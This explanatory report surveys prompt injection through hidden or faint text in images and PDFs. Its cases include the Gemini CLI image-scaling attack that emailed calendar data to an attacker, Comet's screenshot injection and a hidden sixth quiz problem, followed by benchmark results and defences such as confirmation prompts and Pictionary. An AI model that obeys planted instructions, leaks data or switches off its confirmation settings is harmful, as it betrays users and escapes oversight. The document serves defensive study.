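How much hidden text matters depends on what the agent can do after reading it. Three public disclosures from 2025 and 2026 involved agents whose powers ranged from filling in an answer sheet to sending a user's data to a stranger.

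### An image that changes when it shrinks

Many AI products shrink large images before the model receives them. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that an image can look harmless at full size but contain readable text after shrinking. This happens because shrinking combines many pixels into fewer, and some of the original pixels affect the result more than others.

Image-scaling attacks are older than today's models. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes a 2019 example in which a picture of sheep became a picture of a wolf when scaled down. According to *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025), earlier attacks mainly targeted computer vision systems that required images of a fixed size. A vision-language model can also read sentences in the scaled-down image and, if it has tools, may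 act on them.

Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that lets an agent take actions in other applications. The user uploaded an image that looked ordinary, but the smaller version that the model received contained the attacker's instructions. Gemini CLI showed no preview of that version, so the user never saw them. The model followed the instructions and, without the user being asked for approval, called Zapier's tools to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

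The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI product Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, a Google platform for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image but gave the model the smaller one, so even a careful user could not have seen what the model received. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that a victim is less likely to discover the attack when the product never shows the smaller image.

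These demonstrations prove that the attack is possible, but Trail of Bits doesn't say how many attempts it made, so we can't tell how often the attack would succeed. It describes the theft of data step by step only for Gemini CLI. Products also shrink images in different ways, and the researchers had to study each product before attacking it. An attacker who didn't know which product the victim used would have a harder task.

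### Whose default settings were unsafe

Gemini CLI has a setting that marks a connected tool service as trusted. When the setting is on, Gemini CLI runs that service's calls without asking the user. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which turns this setting on.

Google disagreed that this was a security vulnerability. According to a summary by the news aggregator AllMind, *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, Google acknowledged the findings but said the attack works only if users override the default safety settings. The summary is second-hand, so Google may have put it differently.

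Both accounts can be true, because Gemini CLI could ask for confirmation by default and Zapier's standard configuration could turn that off. But a user who copied Zapier's configuration might not realise that it removed a safeguard. Google also didn't address the hidden text in its reply. Even with confirmation turned on, the model would still receive text that the user had not seen, and could repeat a false claim from that text in its answer.

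Trail of Bits recommended that developers limit the dimensions of uploaded images rather than shrink them, even by the least vulnerable method. If a product must change an image, the company said, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, even in command-line and programming tools. It most strongly recommended requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call.

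An upload limit would remove this attack, but someone with a large scan would have to split or shrink it before uploading, and shrinking makes small print harder to read. A preview is less disruptive but requires someone to look at it. A user who uploads one receipt might check the preview, but a company that processes thousands overnight has nobody to do so.

### Faint text in a Comet screenshot

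Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant that can answer questions about a user's screenshot of a page. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant could pick up text too faint for a person to notice and treat it as a command. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

In this case the words were already in the original screenshot, in a colour so close to the background that people would miss them. Comet extracted them and passed them to its language model without separating them from the user's question. The attacker could then instruct the assistant to use its browser tools.

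Those tools act with the user's own access, so the assistant can reach a bank or email account if the user has signed in to it. Browsers normally enforce a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, but Chaikin and Sahib point out that it offers no protection here because the assistant acts as the user. They warn that an attacker could steal money or private data this way, but they don't report an actual theft. They published a demonstration but no success rate.

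Brave found the problem and reported it to Perplexity on 1 October 2025. It gave notice on 2 October that it planned to publish, and released the details on 21 October. Chaikin and Sahib report no reply from Perplexity. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* says Perplexity allegedly marked some reports "not applicable", but those concerned CometJacking, a separate attack that uses malicious links.

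Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet used OCR to read the screenshot, but they could not confirm it because Comet's code is not public. If it did, Perplexity could have the harness check the OCR transcript for suspicious instructions or show it to the user. Neither fix would be possible if the model read the faint words directly from the image, because there would be no transcript.

They recommended that browsers keep agentic browsing, in which the assistant takes actions, separate from ordinary browsing. An assistant should open websites or read emails only when the user explicitly asks it to. This would limit what a hidden command could make the assistant do, because asking about a screenshot would not by itself give it permission to open an inbox.

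The same post describes an attack on another AI browser, Fellou, that needed no hidden text. Fellou had some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted input. When a user asked it to go to a website, it sent the page's content to its model, even though the user hadn't asked for a summary. Visible text written by an attacker could then change the task before the user had read that text. Making text visible therefore protects users only if they have a chance to read it before the agent acts.

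Brave has a commercial interest in finding faults in its rivals. It was building its own assistant that could browse and complete transactions, as Chaikin and Sahib had explained in an earlier post, *Agentic Browser Security*. But they described the problem as "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers rather than Perplexity's alone, and they delayed publishing a flaw in Opera Neon, another such browser, at its maker's request.

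### A quiz with a sixth problem

In the Gemini CLI and Comet cases, the attackers' instructions were plainly hostile. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested a harmless request. He gave Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a PDF of an algebra quiz and asked each for a complete worked answer sheet.

The quiz had two versions that looked identical on the page. Each had five problems, an example marked as ungraded and an optional challenge. The second version also had material that appeared only in its text layer, including a sixth problem (a quadratic equation with the solutions 3 and 8). Howard used a new session for each test and did not tell the assistants about the hidden text.

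With the ordinary version, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem correctly. Claude wrote that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex also said that the problem was not part of the visible quiz and that it treated embedded notes to AI systems "as document content, not instructions", and then solved it.

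The altered file contained several other changes, and the assistants handled those differently.

| Hidden change | What both assistants did |
|---|---|
| A sixth algebra problem | Solved it |
| A request to name the model's provider and version | Gave no visible answer |
| A request involving a cryptographic signature | Did not comply |
| An instruction based on the film *The Shining* | Did not reproduce the phrase |
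| Two visible questions in reverse order | Answered them in the printed order |

The assistants may have accepted the sixth problem because it looked like part of the task, since another equation fits on an algebra answer sheet in a way that a request for a digital signature does not. A rule against following instructions in documents wouldn't solve this, because every quiz problem is an instruction, and the user wanted the assistants to follow the five visible ones.

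Howard objects that the user asked for answers to the quiz, and the quiz had only five questions. By solving a sixth, the assistants let hidden text decide how much work to do. They could have mentioned the extra problem and asked whether to include it. However, if a teacher had hidden the problem by accident, an assistant that solved it and pointed out the discrepancy would have been helpful.

The evidence is four answer sheets, one from each assistant for each version of the quiz. They show that the behaviour can happen, but they are far too few to estimate how often. If each assistant solved hidden problems only half the time, both would still do so in a quarter of experiments like this one. In another run, the assistants might also have followed the requests they ignored in this one.

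Howard also didn't control how either product processed the PDF. Both assistants identified which problems were on the printed page, which suggests that they received an image of the page or information about its layout as well as the extracted text. An answer sheet records only what an assistant wrote, so it doesn't show why the assistant solved the problem.

One section of Howard's discussion is titled "The Defense Is Not Just Another Warning", and Codex's answer sheet supports that view. Codex stated a sensible rule about embedded text without being told to, but still did the extra work. Anthropic and OpenAI had no obvious bug to fix, because software is supposed to read a PDF's text layer.

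### Hidden text in courts and offices

People already hide requests to AI models in real documents. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, August 2026) reported that someone had hidden text in a court document telling any AI model that read it to take their side. Later that month, *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (LawFuel, 2026) reported that a Connecticut court had sanctioned a self-represented litigant for hiding text aimed at AI.

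The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* (2026) describes how academics might hide prompts in their papers to influence any AI that reviews them. Journals normally forbid reviewers from using AI, so the prompts would affect only reviewers who broke that rule.

Hidden text can cause harm even when the model uses no tools. If a clerk asks for a summary of a filing, hidden text in the filing can make the summary favour one side. The clerk may read the whole summary without learning why it is biased.

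Hidden text can also move from one document to another. Willison (2026) discussed an attack in which Microsoft's Copilot reads hidden instructions in a document and may copy them into a new one. If someone later uses the new document with Copilot, the instructions can take effect again, even without the original file. Researchers gave Microsoft 144 days to work on a fix before the attack became public. As of late July 2026, no fix covered the whole class of attack.

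Deleting all invisible text before a model reads a document, as a safety measure, would also remove useful text. Schlegel, in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, notes that many scanned court filings have an invisible text layer, created by OCR, that makes them searchable. That layer is the only machine-readable copy of the words on the page. Schlegel also mentions black bars that appear to cover protected information while the words underneath remain searchable. A model could read and repeat those words even if nobody had tried to attack it.

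A better check would compare the two versions. Software could turn each page into an image, run OCR on it and look for sentences that appear only in the text layer. OCR mistakes would often cause small differences, but a whole extra algebra problem would stand out. The check would not have worked for Comet, because the faint words were part of the image and OCR might have read them as easily as any others.

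### Matching the safeguard to the gap

The gap between what the user saw and what the model received was different in each of the three disclosures, so one safeguard would not have closed them all. Neither Trail of Bits nor Brave reports testing the measures it recommended. The entries below are inferences from how each case worked.

| Safeguard | Gemini CLI | Comet | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on image size | Removes the need to shrink the image | No effect | No effect |
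| Preview of the image or page | Reveals the text if it shows the smaller image | Shows the same faint text | Shows only the printed quiz |
| Preview of extracted text | Helps only if the system extracts text | Reveals the text if the system extracts it | Reveals the sixth problem |
| Confirmation before sensitive actions | Gives the user a chance to stop the email | Gives the user a chance to stop the browser action | No effect, since the assistants only wrote an answer |

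A preview is useful only if it shows the model's actual input. Vertex AI Studio displayed an image, but not the one the model received. For a PDF, the user would need to see both the page and the extracted text. Few people would read both for a long document, so highlighting the differences would be more practical.

The user can also see text that the model doesn't. The security company LayerX found that a web page's styling can make a browser display words that differ from those in the page's code. An assistant that reads only the code may then give the user dangerous advice about what is on the screen. A preview of the extracted text would help here too, because the user could see that the assistant had read different text.

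Apart from Microsoft, the vendors that LayerX contacted said the problem was out of scope and involved social engineering, which means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. Google, in its reply to Trail of Bits, also treated the problem as outside the product's normal security. This helps attackers, because the company that makes the model can regard a misleading page as someone else's problem, and the user cannot tell that the assistant read a different page from the one they saw.

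### What confirmation can stop

Asking the user before an action doesn't require the model to recognise an attack. The chance of a harmful action can be written as

*P*(harm) = *P*(model follows the text) × *P*(call runs | model follows the text)

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the second probability was essentially 1 because Zapier's calls ran automatically. Suppose a model follows one hidden instruction in ten. If every resulting call runs, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. If the user has to approve each call and wrongly approves one in five, the attack succeeds 2% of the time, even though the model is just as easy to mislead.

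The harness has to enforce this pause, because a model that has already accepted the attacker's instructions can't be relied on to stop and ask. The request must also contain enough detail for the user to judge it. Someone who uses Zapier every day might think a message that names only the tool looks reasonable, but would be much less likely to approve it by mistake if it showed the calendar entries and an unfamiliar email address.

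Users will stop reading approval requests if an agent asks too often. Looking up an exchange rate seldom needs approval, but sending private data to a new address does. Trail of Bits limits its advice to sensitive calls, which should keep interruptions down. Developers still have to decide which calls are sensitive, and a tool such as a web browser can do both harmless and dangerous things.

Confirmation can also fail if the agent can turn it off. Trail of Bits notes that earlier attacks on coding agents bypassed confirmation by changing configuration settings. An agent's ordinary file-editing tools should therefore have no access to the settings that control approval. Instructions in images are also still a problem for coding agents. In July, *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* (Antipov, 2026) reported on GhostCommit, an attack that uses an image to make an AI assistant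 leak a project's secrets.

A confirmation request before sending a message can come too late, because a browser assistant such as Comet may already have opened private pages that have nothing to do with the user's question. Brave advises keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, which would restrict access before the assistant reads anything private.

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions does not prevent a wrong answer that involves no such action. Suppose the traveller's receipt were a PDF with a fourth item, priced at 5 euros, that appeared only in its text layer. The agent might add it to the other three, get 35.20 euros and report 38.72 dollars instead of 33.22. The traveller would expect every tool call, so a request to approve the calculator would not reveal the extra item. The traveller could notice it only if the reply listed the prices.

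## How often agents obey text in images

Trail of Bits and Brave showed that an agent can obey text its user never noticed, but neither published a success rate. To measure a success rate, researchers must attack the same agents many times and decide beforehand what counts as obeying.

### Fake shops, inboxes and news pages

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each case paired a harmless request, such as buying the cheapest glasses, with an instruction on the page to do something else. Just over half of the instructions were to leak private data and also do something unauthorised, such as deleting a file, and the rest were to do one or the other. The instructions appeared in pop-ups on the shopping, travel and news sites, and as ordinary messages in Messenger and email. A person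 would have noticed them easily, but the test assumes that the user has handed over the task and isn't watching.

Computer-use agents, which work from screenshots and can control the whole machine, faced 219 of the cases. Browser-use agents, which act only on web pages, faced the other 87. Any step towards the attacker's goal counted as an attempt, and an attack succeeded only if the agent completed every necessary step. Three language models read the log of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted or completed the attack. On 100 logs that the researchers also labelled by hand, the vote matched their labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

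Each cell below gives the share of attacks attempted, then the share completed.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0.0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
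| GPT-5, browser use | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are not a guide to current products. They are still useful for seeing what raises or lowers a rate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed every Amazon attack as a browser agent and 31.7% as a computer-use agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra defences in Anthropic's computer-use software. Those defences may explain part of it, but on Messenger the computer-use agent completed a larger share of attacks than the browser agent, and the two kinds of agent had different tasks. The browser agents' Messenger rates also come from ten cases, each run three times.

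The browser agents could read the injected words in the page's code as well as on the screen. DeepSeek-V3, which takes only text as input, attempted every attack on the three pop-up sites. The computer-use rates are therefore better evidence of how often agents obey text in images.

The user's request made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.67% of the email attacks when asked to write replies, but 16.67% when asked for a summary. An instruction to send something fits the task of writing replies, much as a sixth equation fitted an algebra quiz.

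An attack can also fail because the agent can't carry out the steps, so counting only completed attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate computers, attempted 78.95% of the Amazon attacks but completed none for this reason.

### Cancers described as healthy tissue

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had no tools and only described pictures. The researchers used 18 medical images, including scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin, each showing a confirmed cancer. They added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, which they typed into the chat, printed in the image itself, or printed in another image sent just before. A doctor then judged whether each answer had missed the cancer.

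| Model | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Because the models missed many cancers even without an attack, Clusmann and colleagues define the attack success rate as the increase in misses, which was 67 percentage points for GPT-4o. The averages cover all 594 attacks, including the typed ones, so they don't measure only the effect of text in images. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, tiny or low-contrast text that a person could easily overlook did about as much harm as large, clear text, but low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models.

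Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer did not protect GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Reka Core. A sentence asking for ethical behaviour cut successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not protect the other three models.

### Signs an agent should follow

Both studies added only hostile instructions, so a model that ignored all text in images would have scored perfectly. But a self-driving car that ignored all text would drive past a "road closed" sign. An agent must let some of the text it sees override the user's request and ignore the rest, even though both kinds arrive as pixels with no record of who put them there. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this problem trust boundary confusion.

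The researchers call a sign helpful if acting on it leads to a plan that meets safety rules, and misleading if acting on it breaks those rules or takes the agent away from what the user wanted. A genuine warning that overrides the user's request fits both definitions, so the labels depended on the researchers' judgement of each sign.

Chang and colleagues tested seven models on 250 image-editing cases and 100 household cases. The agents received the same kinds of scene and request with either a helpful or a misleading sign. In one household task, the user wants a credit card put on a shelf. A helpful sign might warn of wet paint, while a misleading one tells the agent to throw the card away. In the image-editing tasks, a helpful sign is a copyright notice or a request not to edit the picture, and a misleading one asks for a different or unsafe edit. Most of the models detected over 80% of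 the added text when asked to read it, so models that ignored a sign could usually read it.

To score a case, the researchers compared the agent's plan *A*′ with the plan the user wanted and the plan the sign called for. In simplified form,

Δ = *s*(*A*′, *A*<sub>sign</sub>) − *s*(*A*′, *A*<sub>user</sub>)

where *s* is a similarity score based on the order of the steps, the words they share and their meaning. If Δ is above zero, the agent followed the sign. A good agent has a high rate for helpful signs and a low rate for misleading ones. The measure has a weakness, because a plan that did everything the user asked and then added one harmful step could still be closer to the user's plan. It would count as having resisted the sign.

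The table gives the share of signs each model followed, with and without the defence that Chang and colleagues propose. The figures appear to come from the editing tasks.

| Model | Misleading, no defence | Helpful, no defence | Misleading, with defence | Helpful, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
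| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Undefended GPT-5 would tie for first place in an ordinary injection test, but the second column shows that it also ignored nearly all the warnings. Chang and colleagues write that most models followed misleading signs more readily than helpful ones, and that the household tasks were the worst. In this table, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits that pattern.

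The wording of a sign also mattered, so a model that resists one version of an attack may obey another. On GPT-4o, the most effective wording raised the average for misleading signs from 7.78% to 28.67%, while adding more attention-getting elements lowered it to 4.67%.

### Three model calls instead of one

The defence splits the work into three calls to the same model. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second compares that list with the user's request and some safety norms for the setting, then labels the text helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan. If the label is "helpful", the model plans from the sign and is not given the user's request in this call. If the label is "misleading", the model is instructed to ignore the sign.

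Neither of the first two calls is enough alone. With only the listing step, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 36.0% of misleading signs, up from 5.5%, because it now processed text it had previously missed. With only the judging step, Gemini and Claude followed almost no signs, whether misleading or helpful. Chang and colleagues also tried a filter that removed any instruction it found in an image. On GPT-4o, the filter blocked all the helpful signs as well as the misleading ones.

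The method makes three calls in sequence for each plan, and the delay matters more in a car than in an image editor. To shorten it, the researchers suggest training smaller models to do the first two steps. They wrote separate instructions for each setting, so the results may not carry over to places with signs that those instructions don't anticipate.

The defence did much worse against images with faint pixel changes calculated to steer one particular model. Without a defence, these attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded up to 94.22% of the time. With the three-call system, they still succeeded between 33.56% and 56.22% of the time, whereas recompressing the image as a JPEG cut the rate to 8% or less. The attacks barely transferred to other models, succeeding at most 1.33% of the time against GPT-4o.

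Chang and colleagues also tried single examples with a robot arm, edited street scenes and a drone choosing a rooftop. In the drone example, a sign labelled a roof safe for landing although people were standing on it. The defended system could reject the sign's claim because the people were visible in the image. Many signs, however, concern things that can't be checked from a camera image.

### A sheet of paper on a door

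Suppose a robot delivering a parcel finds a paper sign on a building's front door that reads "Wet floor, use other door". The sign could be from a cleaner, or from a thief waiting at the other door.

| Robot's rule | The cleaner wrote it | The thief wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey signs | Delivers safely by the other door | Hands the parcel to the thief |
| Ignore signs | Drives onto a wet floor | Delivers normally |
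| Stop and check | Delivers safely after a delay | Delivers normally after a delay |

A judge that reads only the sign's words and the user's request can't tell the cleaner's sign from the thief's, because both are the same in the two cases. The three-call defence would probably label both signs helpful, since they are worded like a normal safety notice.

The right choice depends on *q*, the probability that the sign is genuine, and on what each mistake costs. If driving onto a wet floor costs 300 dollars on average and losing the parcel costs 100, the expected cost is 300*q* dollars for ignoring the sign and 100(1 − *q*) for obeying it. Obeying is cheaper whenever *q* is above 25%. At *q* = 90%, the expected cost is 10 dollars for obeying and 270 for ignoring. But if the robot can find out whether the sign is genuine by calling reception, at a cost of 2 dollars in lost time, calling is cheaper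 than obeying whenever *q* is below 98%.

Evidence of origin changes *q*. A notice from the building's management system, sent over a connection the robot can authenticate, would be strong evidence, as would confirmation from a receptionist whose number the robot already had. A phone number printed on the sheet would be worthless because the thief could have printed it, and a logo or an official tone is hardly better. A scannable code that leads to the building's own records would help only if the record named the door and the date, because otherwise anyone could use a photocopy of last month's sign.

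The sheet also combines a claim that the floor is wet with an instruction to go elsewhere. The robot might confirm the claim by looking for a puddle or a warning cone, but a wet floor doesn't prove that the other door is safe. A sensible rule would let an unverified sign stop the robot, but redirect it only to entrances the building has approved. Pranksters could still delay deliveries by putting up false signs, though a delay is less harmful than a stolen parcel.

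### What developers report in 2026

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection attacks in the system cards that accompany its new models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the rates depended heavily on the agent's task. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

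Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says resistance to injection improved most in coding, computer use and browser use. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. If that is the same Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5.1 less than 2.0% of the time.

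The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence of progress, because both models took the same test. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also a strong result, but the true rate may not be zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of independent attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. These figures don't separate text in images from other injected text. They also leave out the share of genuine warnings that the agent followed, so they can't rule out that it ignored genuine warnings along with injected text, as GPT-5 did in the sign test.

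### Why the rates don't line up

GPT-5 completed 96.5% of the Amazon attacks in Cao and colleagues' test, which put a pop-up in the middle of a shopping task and included its words in the page's code. It followed none of the misleading signs in Chang and colleagues' test, where each sign was a line of text in the corner of a picture.

The studies also define a successful attack differently. Cao and colleagues count finished tasks, Chang and colleagues count plans that favour the sign's instruction, and Clusmann and colleagues measure the increase in missed cancers. Some rates are per attempt, and others are the share of targets for which at least one of 15 or 200 attempts succeeded. VPI-Bench uses a fixed set of attacks, while Anthropic tested Claude's browser extension with an automated attacker that tries many known techniques and combines them. A 2% success rate is more reassuring when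 the attacker adapts than when the attacks are fixed.

### Why a low rate still matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1%, the formula gives 63% after 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because some targets resist every version of an attack. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. At that rate, the formula predicts more than 78.6% after eight attempts, but the measured rate took about 200 attempts to reach that level. Repeated attempts against one resistant target therefore succeed less often than the formula implies.

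Most attackers don't need to hit a particular target, though. If *n* agents each obey with probability *p*, the expected number of victims is *np*, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 100,000 agents read a planted page and one in a thousand obeys it, the attacker can expect about 100 victims from that single page.

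## Rendering tool outputs as images to weaken injected instructions

How often an agent obeys injected instructions depends partly on whether the model receives them as text or as an image. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models two conflicting instructions, one as ordinary text and one printed in an image. All six followed the text more often, from 2 times as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 300 times for Kimi-K2.6. In September 2026 the researchers, from ETH Zurich and Leiden University, published Pictionary, a defence that uses this preference by showing the model its tool outputs as pictures of text.

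### Text against image

Each of the 21 pairs of instructions asked for two things that no single reply could satisfy, such as the words HELLO and GOODBYE, or answers in French and German. The researchers varied which instruction was in the image and whether the image or the text came first. They ran each pair five times in each of the four resulting arrangements, for 420 queries per model. They used no system prompt and framed both instructions identically, so any preference should come from the format.

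When given each instruction alone, all six models followed it almost every time in either format, so they could read text in an image and act on it.

Kimi-K2.6 clearly followed the text far more often than the image, but the factor of 300 is imprecise. With 420 queries, a ratio that high is possible only if the model followed the image about once, and one more such reply would have roughly halved it.

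Zhang and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from training. Developers mainly use written examples to teach models to follow instructions, while images appear in training mostly as things to describe or answer questions about.

### What the harness changes

Pictionary leaves the model as it is and adds a step to the harness:

1. The harness runs a tool call and receives the result as text.
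2. It draws that text in black on a white background, with about 65 characters per line.
3. It puts the picture in the tool-output message in place of the text.
4. The model reads the picture, while the system prompt, the user's request and the tool descriptions remain ordinary text.

The harness converts every tool output into an image, because it usually can't detect which ones an attacker could have written. It keeps all of the original content and wording. In the receipt example, the model would read the exchange rate of 1.10 from an image of the search results, and even the calculator's 33.22 would be shown as an image. Any instruction planted on the exchange-rate page would also appear in an image.

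Rendering tool outputs as images uses format to separate untrusted content from trusted text. An attacker can write text that imitates a user's message or a system label, but it will still be inside the image.

Long outputs need to be split across several images. The text in one very tall image can become too small to read when the image is shrunk, and Anthropic's interface rejected images over 8,000 pixels high. On seven tasks with long outputs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 83% of the time when it received the outputs as text, 20% when it received them as a single image, and 70% when they were split into images of 40 lines each.

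### Fixed attacks on AgentDojo

The main security test used *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built to measure how well agents resist indirect prompt injection. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text appears in a tool's output.

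After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts, inboxes and bookings to see whether the user and the attacker each got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Their first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs of tasks and attacks. The version Zhang and colleagues used has 949 pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026).

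Zhang and colleagues selected 130 pairs and tried seven fixed attacks on each. They counted a pair as successfully attacked if any of the seven attacks worked. The table shows seven of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, pictures | User's task completed, text | User's task completed, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
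| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 71.4% | 64.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 32.3% | 23.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 41.5% | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 63.8% | 52.0% |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve because attacks delivered as text succeeded on only one pair out of 130 (0.8%). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, images halved the attack success rate, but attacks still succeeded on more than two in five pairs. Gemini also completed more of the users' tasks with images, partly because some attacks delivered as text had disrupted the format of its answers.

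AgentDojo is a limited test of agents' everyday work. Most of its tasks are simple and take an average of three steps, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found cases where the planted text overwrites something the agent needs, such as the bill it is supposed to pay, so even an agent that resists the attack cannot complete the task.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

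A defence can block a known set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who studies it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore made AgentDojo extensible, so researchers could add attacks designed for a particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On AgentDojo, the success rate against two defences that relied on changes to the prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%.

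Zhang and colleagues therefore had two automated systems search for attacks on Pictionary, and paid seven experts to do the same. The experts spent 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000, and could change their approach after seeing the agent's replies and tool calls. They submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with text or with pictures.

The researchers then pooled the attacks from all three sources and tried them on six models, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. For a model *m* and a format *f*, the pooled rate is

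*R*(*m*, *f*) = (pairs on which at least one attack succeeds) / (all pairs)

This is a demanding measure. If one attack works on two of ten pairs and another works on two different pairs, each has a success rate of 20%, but the pooled rate is 40%.

| Model | Pooled rate, text | Pooled rate, pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
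| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Pictionary clearly helped the first three models. The fall for Claude Haiku 4.5 is the largest, but the researchers had used a system prompt that told that model to act without asking for clarification. With the default prompt, no attack succeeded in the reported trials, often because the model put off financial actions that were not fully specified.

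There is very little evidence that rendering tool outputs as images helps the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The paper gives 45 pairs as the total for every model, but the percentages for these two fit 42 pairs, the number the experts attempted. If the total was 42, each model had one fewer compromised pair with images than with text. Most of the few attacks that worked on these models as text also worked as images.

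Rendering tool outputs as images nearly halved the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but gave the model almost no protection against other attacks. Any attack that succeeds can still trigger calls to the agent's tools unless a check outside the model blocks them.

The pooled rates are a worst case only among the attacks these searches found. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that stronger automated attackers could mislead models that had resisted almost every attack in earlier tests. More capable attacking models also succeeded more often. They didn't test Pictionary, but a better attacker would probably raise its rates as well.

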